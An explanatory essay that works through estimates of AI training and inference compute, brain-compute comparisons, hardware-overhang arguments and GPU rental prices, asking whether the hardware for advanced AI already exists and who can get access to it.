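# Whether the Hardware for Advanced AI Already Exists, and How Compute Markets Could Change Access to It

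## What compute is, how it is rented, and three meanings of "already in place"

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. The word can mean an amount of calculation or time on the machines that do it. Nearly all compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which cost so much that even some of the best-known AI companies rent them. Some people think the hardware for very capable AI is already in place and that cloud rental lets almost anyone use it. Others respond that each new generation of systems needs machines nobody has built yet, or that something other than hardware is holding AI back.

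They are often arguing about different claims. "Already in place" can mean that the world has enough hardware to run advanced AI, that it has enough to train it, or that someone who owns no hardware can get access to enough. Telling these claims apart requires a few terms and two formulas.

### Chips, training and inference

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip in FLOP per second. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains that a GPU can do many calculations at the same time, unlike an ordinary processor. People also use "GPU" loosely for any AI chip, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's H100 has become the common yardstick, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing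 their peak speeds.

An AI model is essentially a large set of learned numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on text or other data, split into small units called tokens, and adjusts the parameters as it goes. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Training and inference make different demands on hardware. During training, the GPUs have to keep combining their results, so developers join them with fast links into a cluster that works on one job. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites this figure along with plans for clusters of more than 100,000. During inference, separate copies of a model don't need to exchange results, so an operator can spread them over smaller sites in different places.

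Before the training run that produces a named model, developers test designs at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that just under 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. These figures have wide error bars, and they measure spending, which doesn't match FLOP exactly because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Similarly, in the development of the speech model Moshi, design and tuning took 71% of the compute and training the final models took less than 4%, according to *Environmental Footprint of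 GenAI Research* (2026).

So a final run costs far less than developing a model from scratch. A latecomer might spend less on development because, as Denain and Wu point out, a company that already knows what worked for the leaders should be able to skip much of the searching. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### From model size to GPU-hours

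Two rules of thumb connect the size of a model to the amount of hardware somebody has to buy or rent. The first estimates the calculation:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4 more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only these active parameters count. The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, but this is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues report.

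The other formula turns FLOP into GPU-hours, the usual unit of rental, one GPU-hour being the use of one GPU for one hour:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The peak comes from the chip's data sheet. An H100's peak is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and roughly double that in an 8-bit format. No real run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and for other chips to finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group's database of AI models, gives 30–50% of peak as typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues allow for 20–60%. The percentage is lower for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model makes attempts and learns from their scores, because generating the attempts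 uses the chips less efficiently.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP above. If its H100s achieved 40% of their peak, the run would take about 26 million GPU-hours, or some 3,000 years on one H100 and about 67 days on 16,384. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, since the same cluster would take about 134 days at 20% of peak and about 45 days at 60%.

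Smaller models need far less compute. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers, as reported by PPC Land, give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a five-hundredth of Llama's total. On the same assumptions, training takes about 52,000 GPU-hours, or 34 days on 64 H100s. A small company could plausibly rent 64 GPUs for a month, which is very different from renting 16,384 joined by fast links.

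The second formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate FLOP from hardware records. OpenAI said that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, running for roughly 2,500 days. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak, Epoch AI estimates a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When both methods can be applied to the same model, their results usually agree to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough for most arguments about whether hardware is sufficient.

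### Owning and renting

A developer with enough money can buy its own chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google, the largest owner, had around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. But even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of the compute they use, and OpenAI owned no significant AI compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its spending.

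They rent mainly from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They also rent from neoclouds, smaller firms that mostly rent out GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* gives CoreWeave, Lambda, Voltage Park and Crusoe as the main examples. These categories are not strict. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, although both are competitors.

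A renter's access to compute depends on the contract. With on-demand rental, the customer starts a machine when one is free, pays for the time used and stops at will. *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, the price guide of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes billing by the second. With a reserved contract, the customer gives up that flexibility for a lower price or guaranteed capacity. AWS customers commit for one or three years. Neocloud contracts can run longer. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* reports an average contract length of five years, up from four, and a backlog of $66.8 billion in signed business, up from $15 billion.

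Spot rental is among the cheapest ways to rent compute. The provider rents out spare capacity and can reclaim it when needed, so spot machines suit work that can be interrupted and resumed. A large training run on them would have to save its progress frequently and handle losing chips partway through.

Being able to start one GPU on demand also doesn't guarantee access to thousands on the same fast network. For that, AWS sells reservations for clusters of GPU machines, called Capacity Blocks. Very large runs take even more preparation. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, requires months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

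The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, gave its preliminary understanding of the compute trade in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). It understands that private, undisclosed agreements between two parties carry most of the economic value, and that prices can vary dramatically between providers, regions and kinds of contract. The on-demand rates on a cloud company's website are real prices, but they are a poor guide to what a buyer of 20,000 GPUs pays or whether that many are available.

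### Three claims in one phrase

With this in hand, the three meanings of "already in place" come apart fairly easily.

The claim about running advanced AI is that the world has enough hardware to do so. It concerns the total stock of hardware, because inference doesn't have to happen in one place. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

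The training claim is that the world has enough hardware to train such a system. The total matters less than how much of it is in one cluster, for how many months, and how much is left over for experiments.

The access claim is that someone who owns no hardware can get enough of it. This is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which probably had access to more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it may be false of a university department. The claim therefore needs to specify who wants the hardware and how many GPUs they need.

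The running claim can be true while the access claim is false. Suppose one copy of an advanced system runs on 16 H100s, so that the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation could run a million copies. A university laboratory wants to train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 16,384 linked GPUs for about ten weeks. That is only about a thousandth of the world's stock, but the laboratory can't rent a suitable cluster if other customers hold all of them on contracts of several years.

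Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's existing Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year.

The laboratory in the example might still rent 16 GPUs and run one copy if the developer had released the system as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If the developer kept the parameters private, the laboratory could pay to send questions to the system over the internet and would need no GPUs. Using an advanced system, running one's own copy and training a new one are three levels of access, but people use "access to compute" for all three without distinguishing them.

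"Advanced AI" may mean today's strongest systems, human-level systems, or something beyond. For today's strongest systems, the running and training claims are true, because companies trained them on existing machines and serve them to hundreds of millions of people. Only the access claim remains open. For human-level systems, the running and training claims depend on how much compute such a system needs, and there is no agreed figure. People who think the best current models are already at human level will answer differently from people who don't. For systems beyond human level, there isn't even a rough example to reason from, so confidence either way seems hard to justify.

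Whether the hardware is already in place also depends on the date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so an argument that failed in 2023 because there was too little hardware may not fail for that reason now.

### Four views and where they part

One view is that the world already has enough chips to run many powerful systems as soon as somebody develops the software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses its title as the term for this situation. A second view is that rental opens this hardware to people who could never afford to build a data centre. A third, opposed to both, is that the next generation of systems will need clusters that don't exist yet, so whoever can build them will keep the lead. A fourth is that algorithms and data are a tighter constraint than hardware, partly because of what USCC calls the "data wall", the point at which developers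 have largely used up the training data that still improves their models.

People who hold these views disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls quickly, a cluster too small for a task today may be large enough in a few years with no added chips. They also disagree about whether rented or scattered chips can do the work of one large cluster, and the access claim depends on this when the goal is training. Finally, they disagree about whether exchanges and futures for compute would bring in new users or mainly help existing users manage their costs. The White House took the first view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to the CFTC, recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get it on a large scale.

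## The view that enough hardware already exists

People who think the world already has enough hardware usually compare computers with the human brain. A brain can do everything a human-level AI system would have to do, so a computer that does as much calculation as a brain should be powerful enough to run such a system. If existing computers can do that much calculation, only the software is missing.

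### How much calculation a brain does

A well-known early estimate, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did a similar job. By his count, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. He then multiplied by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

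Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody has measured what share of a brain goes into a chess game. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain. Moravec recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that an earlier estimate began with the same 10⁹ operations for the retina but scaled up by the number of nerve cells, and got only 10¹³.

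The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of the signals between nerve cells. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each carries perhaps 0.1 to 1 per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling don't add much to this, though some of the experts disagreed.

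He compared this range with estimates from other methods, which he describes more briefly in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

| Estimate | Method | FLOP per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robot vision programs, scaled up from retina to brain by size | 10¹⁴ (instructions) |
| Carlsmith, signals | Signals per second × FLOP per signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
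| Carlsmith, visual cortex | An image-recognition network, scaled up to the brain | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith, energy | The most FLOP that physics allows on the brain's 20 watts | about 7 × 10²¹ |

The energy figure relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The figure isn't a strict upper limit, because the brain may not operate in a way that resembles FLOP. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ below 10%.

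One objection is that numbers this uncertain can't support any conclusion. Neuroscientists know too little about how brains process information to narrow them down. As Carlsmith notes, they have had a map of the connections between a small worm's 302 nerve cells since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

Proponents reply that the world's stock of chips is so large that the uncertainty matters less than one might expect. About 16 million H100-equivalents may have been in operation at the end of 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its peak, together they could run about 6.4 million brain-sized systems at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 64,000 at 10¹⁷, or 6 at 10²¹. So the hardware to run at least one such system probably exists, but whether it could run many depends on which estimate is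 right. These figures also assume that memory and data transfer keep up with the calculation. Carlsmith warns that for this reason they don't show which actual computers would be good enough.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such a system and have had about three years to make it efficient. The card performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, that is close to Moravec's figure for a whole brain, and his forecast that home computers would have that much power before 2030 has held up well.

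Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of signals but takes lower values for both the number of synapses and the cost of each signal. He then cuts the result by a further factor of perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly instead of simulating nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate the circuits of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The analogy is good, but Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the size of the cut. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit.

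Memory may be a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument than calculation. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. That is more than the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes didn't change his probabilities. Jacob Cannell, who had criticised a draft, objects that the stored information is the wrong thing to count. GPUs reach their rated speed only on large, dense blocks of numbers, while most possible connections in a brain don't exist. By his estimate, a GPU system with as many connections as a brain would need about 100 of these cards just to read its memory fast enough.

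If Cannell is right, a hobbyist couldn't run the system at home, but a small company could still afford 100 gaming cards. His objection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that the world has enough hardware to run human-level AI.

### A lifetime of learning, in GPU-hours

A more serious objection is that running a system is not the same as training one. Supporters can reply that a brain does its own training. It takes in experience for a few decades and ends up with an adult's abilities, and this process has a price in FLOP. The following calculation is an illustration that uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30 years of life, or about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds:

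10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 H100-hours

If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a thousand H100s could perform a lifetime of its computation in about a month. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used almost 40 times as much compute. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the lifetime would take 70 million H100-hours, less than three times the 26 million estimated for Llama in the last section. But at 10²¹, the world's entire installed stock of AI chips would need about five years.

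This calculation estimates what 30 years of learning would cost if a computer learned the way a brain does, but nobody has an algorithm that does this. Llama was trained with a much larger budget and a different algorithm, and it still didn't match a 30-year-old person at everything, so a large enough budget doesn't guarantee the result. We also can't use the calculation to estimate how long the search for a better algorithm will take or how much compute the failed attempts will use.

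The price may also leave out the contribution of evolution. Some people think the structure of a newborn's brain holds so much fine-tuned detail that it resembles a learning algorithm already trained over millions of lifetimes. If so, most of the training happened before birth. Byrnes mostly rejects this idea. He thinks a small team of programmers could work out the necessary structure by trial and error, but nobody has done that research yet.

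Who could train an advanced system depends largely on how much more compute training takes than running. Byrnes points out that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. By the rules of thumb in the last section, the ratio for Llama 3.1 405B is about 30,000 if one copy produces 50 tokens a second for a year. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap between brains and current AI. If future systems have a ratio as low as people's, almost anyone who can run one could also train one. Otherwise, there could be many machines able to run a human-level system while training one remained, in Carlsmith's words, "substantially out of reach".

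### If the software comes late

The missing algorithm weakens any forecast that predicts human-level AI from cheap hardware alone. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) describes one such forecast by Moravec and others. They expected processing power greater than a brain's to become cheap within several decades and the software to follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

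In his summary of their work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg writes that critics usually attack the software step, and he takes the criticism seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Important algorithms may depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another, in which case adding researchers wouldn't help much.

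But Shulman and Sandberg also asked what would happen if the critics were right. If hardware is the main constraint, somebody builds the first human-level system as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it, which leaves little computing power for extra copies. If AI systems then start to improve AI, the supply of new hardware limits how fast this can go. If software is the main constraint, hardware keeps improving for years after it has passed the level of a brain, so whoever finds the algorithm can run many copies at once, or a few very fast. Salamon (2011) similarly argues that there may by then be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed.

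Sandberg concludes that people who are pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to arrive late but change things suddenly. He finds it hard to make a coherent case for a late and gradual arrival. A delay caused by software therefore isn't necessarily reassuring.

AI Impacts calls the leftover hardware in this scenario a hardware overhang. The software could instead arrive while the hardware to run it is still expensive, which would make the first powerful systems rare.

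Today's AI doesn't fit neatly into either of Sandberg's cases. Leading developers train their best models on enormous clusters, which looks like the case where hardware is the constraint. Sandberg expected few spare machines in that case because he compared the available hardware with what the system needs to run. But training a current model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer can be short of hardware until training ends and then have enough to run a huge number of copies.

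### From one trained model to millions of copies

A trained model is a file of parameters, and copying it costs almost nothing. In 1998, Moravec expected large computers at a factory to do the training and manufacturers to copy the results into great numbers of robots with weaker processors. He contrasted this with animals, each of which has to learn for itself.

The number of copies that a training cluster can run is easy to estimate. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days on a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second:

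Cluster: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

One copy: 2 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second

Copies: 6.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 million

At 40% of peak, this cluster would have about 160,000 H100s, each running 20 copies.

Training also takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the number of parameters cancels out:

Copies ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

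A cluster can run many copies because the model was trained on a vast amount of data in a short time. The assumptions above imply about 420 trillion training tokens, around 27 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B had. The same formula gives about 160,000 copies with Llama's figures, so three million is a generous estimate.

Another reason the real number would probably be lower is that the calculation assumes chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it, which they generally don't. To produce each new token, a GPU has to read the active parameters from memory. Many copies can share one reading, but each also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. If the chips achieved 4% of their peak rather than 40%, the 3 million copies would become about 300,000. A developer would also want some of the cluster for experiments and for training the next model. But most developers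 have more hardware than one training cluster, so they could run additional copies elsewhere.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a forum post by a writer using the name devrandom, reaches a similar number by a different method, starting with the speed of an actual chip. An H100 produces about 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. This estimate has the advantage of not assuming equal efficiency. But Meta was also using clusters of this size for its 400-billion-parameter model, and if speed falls in proportion to the number of parameters, such a cluster could run only about 200,000 copies of the larger model.

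The post assumes that these ratios will still hold for a human-level model, but here the arguments for plentiful hardware start to conflict. The less compute training requires, the smaller the developer's training cluster would be, and the more an overhang would depend on hardware outside it. If a system learned with as little compute as a brain, but compressed 30 years of learning into 90 days, its training cluster would have the power of only about 120 brains. The developer would need other people's hardware to run a million copies.

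It's also unclear what a million copies could achieve together. Devrandom expects them to divide up tasks and form a "collective superintelligence". Some readers of the post replied that combining many calls to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, had brought only modest gains, and that identical copies might share the same blind spots. Others argued that a developer can train one copy further and send the improvement to all the rest, an advantage no human organisation has. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) leaves the question open because nobody knew how such a system's performance would grow with added hardware.

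The copies might not need to form a greater mind to matter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can take over AI research, we will be able to run far more of them than there are leading human researchers, and that this will speed up progress. But Sandberg doubted in 2010 that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 could achieve in ten, because some steps in research have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Running the copies faster would speed up the thinking between experiments but wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

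### Jones's overhang of unspent money

*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) describes a different kind of overhang, a gap between what companies were spending on training runs and what they could afford. Jones wrote soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and he put the cost of the compute used to train it at about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so he thought it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a much larger version. He estimated that the industry could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times as large as GPT-3's, and he worried that the first might be only months away.

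Some companies had the money to buy the necessary hardware and, if Jones was right, a good reason to do so, but he didn't claim that the chips were sitting idle. GPT-3's hardware came to about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so several companies attempting something 100 times as large could have used up the supply. Jones also listed other possible obstacles, such as connecting 500,000 GPUs and finding 10 trillion tokens of training data.

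Events have largely supported Jones, though they moved more slowly than he feared. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 and used more than the 10 trillion tokens that Jones thought a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 would need. By Denain and Wu's estimate in the last section, OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost just under $500 million in total, about 100 times Jones's figure for GPT-3.

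That spending has used up part of the overhang. In 2020 a company could increase its training budget a hundredfold without straining its finances. Another hundredfold increase, from what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, would bring the cost to nearly $50 billion a year unless compute became cheaper. Jones thought investors might go further if the models proved clearly better than people at a wide range of work, so the limit on spending could keep rising. But companies now have to justify such sums with revenue or borrow in the hope of earning it, and much of the hardware they would buy doesn't exist yet.

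### One word for several claims

Jones and AI Impacts both write about an overhang, but evidence for one of their claims isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a company could easily afford a larger training run even if nobody had spare machines to run the resulting model. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), a short forum post, criticizes researchers for using the term in several ways, often without defining it. When its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author would prefer the term to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which is close to Jones's idea.

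"Overhang" has another sense in debates about whether governments should pause AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes the worry that hardware would keep improving during a five-year ban, so that developers could suddenly train much larger systems when it ended. He looked for the same pattern in other technologies and didn't find it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner might mean a slower transition, because there would be less of a compute overhang. Byrnes thinks it's too late for that argument to matter much, because if a gaming PC can run a human-level system, the overhang is already enormous and a few more years of chip production won't change that much.

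The forum post also explains the problem with the most popular definition. With perfect methods, a developer could train a human-level system on very little hardware, so the claim that enough hardware exists is close to trivially true unless the speaker specifies the methods. With the methods of 2020, the claim was probably false. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that forecasters should ask how much hardware a particular laboratory is using and how much it could use, rather than look at the world's total supply.

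## The view that renting opens this hardware to outsiders

A laboratory can rent far more hardware than it could afford to own. A developer that builds a cluster pays for the chips before it trains anything, and then has to keep them busy for years to recover the cost. A renter pays only for the time it uses. If a chip lasts five years, a 90-day training run takes up about 5% of its working life, and in principle other customers pay for the rest.

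A renter also doesn't have to build a data centre. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, Daniel Roberts, who jointly runs the data-centre operator IREN, says a 50-megawatt data centre takes a global average of 18 months to construct, before anyone installs computers. A site of that size can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 GPUs, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. New generations of GPU arrive roughly every two years, so the builder's chips may already be ageing when the site opens. A renter can switch to newer chips when a contract ends, and the owner bears the loss if the old ones become worthless.

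Renting helps people with irregular needs the most. A research group might want 100 GPUs for one month and none for the rest of the year. It can also rent more GPUs to finish sooner, which someone who owns only 100 can't do. Renting 900 GPUs for 10 days costs the same as renting 100 for 90 days, and gets the same work done if the software runs equally well on both.

### The rent for three training runs

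How far renting opens this hardware to outsiders depends on the size of the run. The illustrative calculation below assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 40% of its peak, and rents for $2.35 an hour, SemiAnalysis's figure for one-year contracts in March 2026.

One GPU-hour: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Rent: total FLOP ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) × $2.35

| Training run | Total FLOP | GPU-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent |
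|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-sized | 3.1 × 10²³ | 215,000 | 100 | $0.5 million |
| GPT-4-sized | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | 6,400 | $33 million |
| The cluster imagined in the last section | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | 160,000 | $820 million |

OpenAI published the total for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, so the second row relies on an outside estimate.

A small start-up or a well-funded research group could afford the half a million dollars needed to rent compute for a GPT-3-sized run. Jones put the compute for GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020, so the same calculation has become roughly ten times cheaper. The second run, the size of GPT-4's, would cost $33 million to rent, which is expensive but not out of the question for a young company. Ornn, a start-up that tracks GPU prices, had eight employees in the spring of 2026 and raised that amount in June in its first large round of funding, according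 to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Very few organisations could pay for the third run.

These figures leave out experiments, failed runs, data and staff. If final runs took the same share of its compute budget as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax or OpenAI, a developer whose final run cost $33 million would spend $145 million to $330 million or more on compute altogether. The hourly price can also exclude smaller costs. The consultancy BCG lists storage, networking, downtime and the hours engineers spend finding faults. If the chips achieved 20% of their peak instead of 40%, every rent in the table would double.

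A less obvious problem is that the calculation applies the hourly price of a one-year contract to a 90-day run. A developer who had to sign for the whole year would pay about $132 million for 6,400 GPUs, four times the figure in the table, though it could use the other nine months for experiments. It could also rent only 1,600 GPUs and train for the full year, which would bring the rent back to $33 million. But a year is a long time to wait when competitors release better models every few months.

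Shorter contracts are available, but they cost more. Roberts told investors that IREN had signed a five-year contract worth $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, and a shorter one worth more than $40 million a year per megawatt. He didn't specify the chips. If they were GB300s, and each megawatt supports about 480 of them, the ratio SemiAnalysis uses, the five-year customer would pay about $5.20 per GPU-hour and the other customer at least $9.50.

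### Models trained on rented machines

Developers have already trained well-known models on rented hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100s at AWS, according to its model card. The head of Stability AI, the start-up that supplied the compute, put the cost at $600,000. Stable Diffusion is close to the ideal case for renting, since a small company without a data centre paid for a model that millions of people went on to use.

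The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi went much further in 2023, when it trained its language model Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s at AWS, using about 7 million GPU-hours. For 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, the formula from the first section gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. The institute was an outsider compared with Google or OpenAI, but it had government funding.

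Renting has become a very large business at the top of the market. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, more than twice the annual rate of up to $15 billion mentioned in the first section. One month's payment would cover the largest run in the table almost four times. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month even though it owns more AI compute than anyone else.

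A developer doesn't need to own a data centre to train a leading model. But it may still need a backer with billions of dollars, and a developer with that kind of backing is hardly an outsider.

### Rents since the 2023 shortage

The H100 was scarce in 2023, when developers rushed to train language models after the success of ChatGPT. BCG reports that its rental price peaked at around $8 an hour in early 2024 and fell to $1.96 by late 2025, but doesn't name the index it used. By then, rental companies had plenty of GPUs and competed to keep them in use. Most people in the trade expected H100 rents to drop further once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became widely available, because Blackwell chips do the same work at a much lower cost.

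Instead, rents rose. SemiAnalysis's index for one-year H100 contracts went from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. Demand from open-weight models, image and video generators, and AI agents that write software was part of the reason. Supply also tightened. The price of one common type of memory was heading for about five times its level of a year earlier, and makers of AI servers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some rental companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters.

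Rents rose much faster for newer chips. Semafor reported in May that the rent for a Blackwell chip had doubled since February. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by late October, rents were up 120% since January for the B200, a Blackwell model, and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H100 itself was up only 35%. The article's figures come from Ornn by way of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These increases weaken the claim that renters can simply move to current hardware, because rents for that hardware have risen most.

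The H100 figures also show that this market is unsteady. Semafor, again using Ornn's data, had reported a 63% rise in one month that spring. If the increase for the whole year was only 35% by October, much of the spring jump must have reversed, unless rents had fallen steeply before it. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* gives a steadier picture for August from Silicon Data, another price-tracking company, whose chief executive said H100 rents had risen about 20% since January and had recently been flat.

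In mid-October, an index of actual neocloud transactions put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A GPT-4-sized training run would cost $38 million at the transaction price and $49 million at the advertised one.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure covers | Reported by |
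|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about $8 | Peak rate, no index or contract length given | BCG |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts, from a survey | SemiAnalysis |
| Late 2025 | $1.96 | No index or contract length given | BCG |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts, from a survey | SemiAnalysis |
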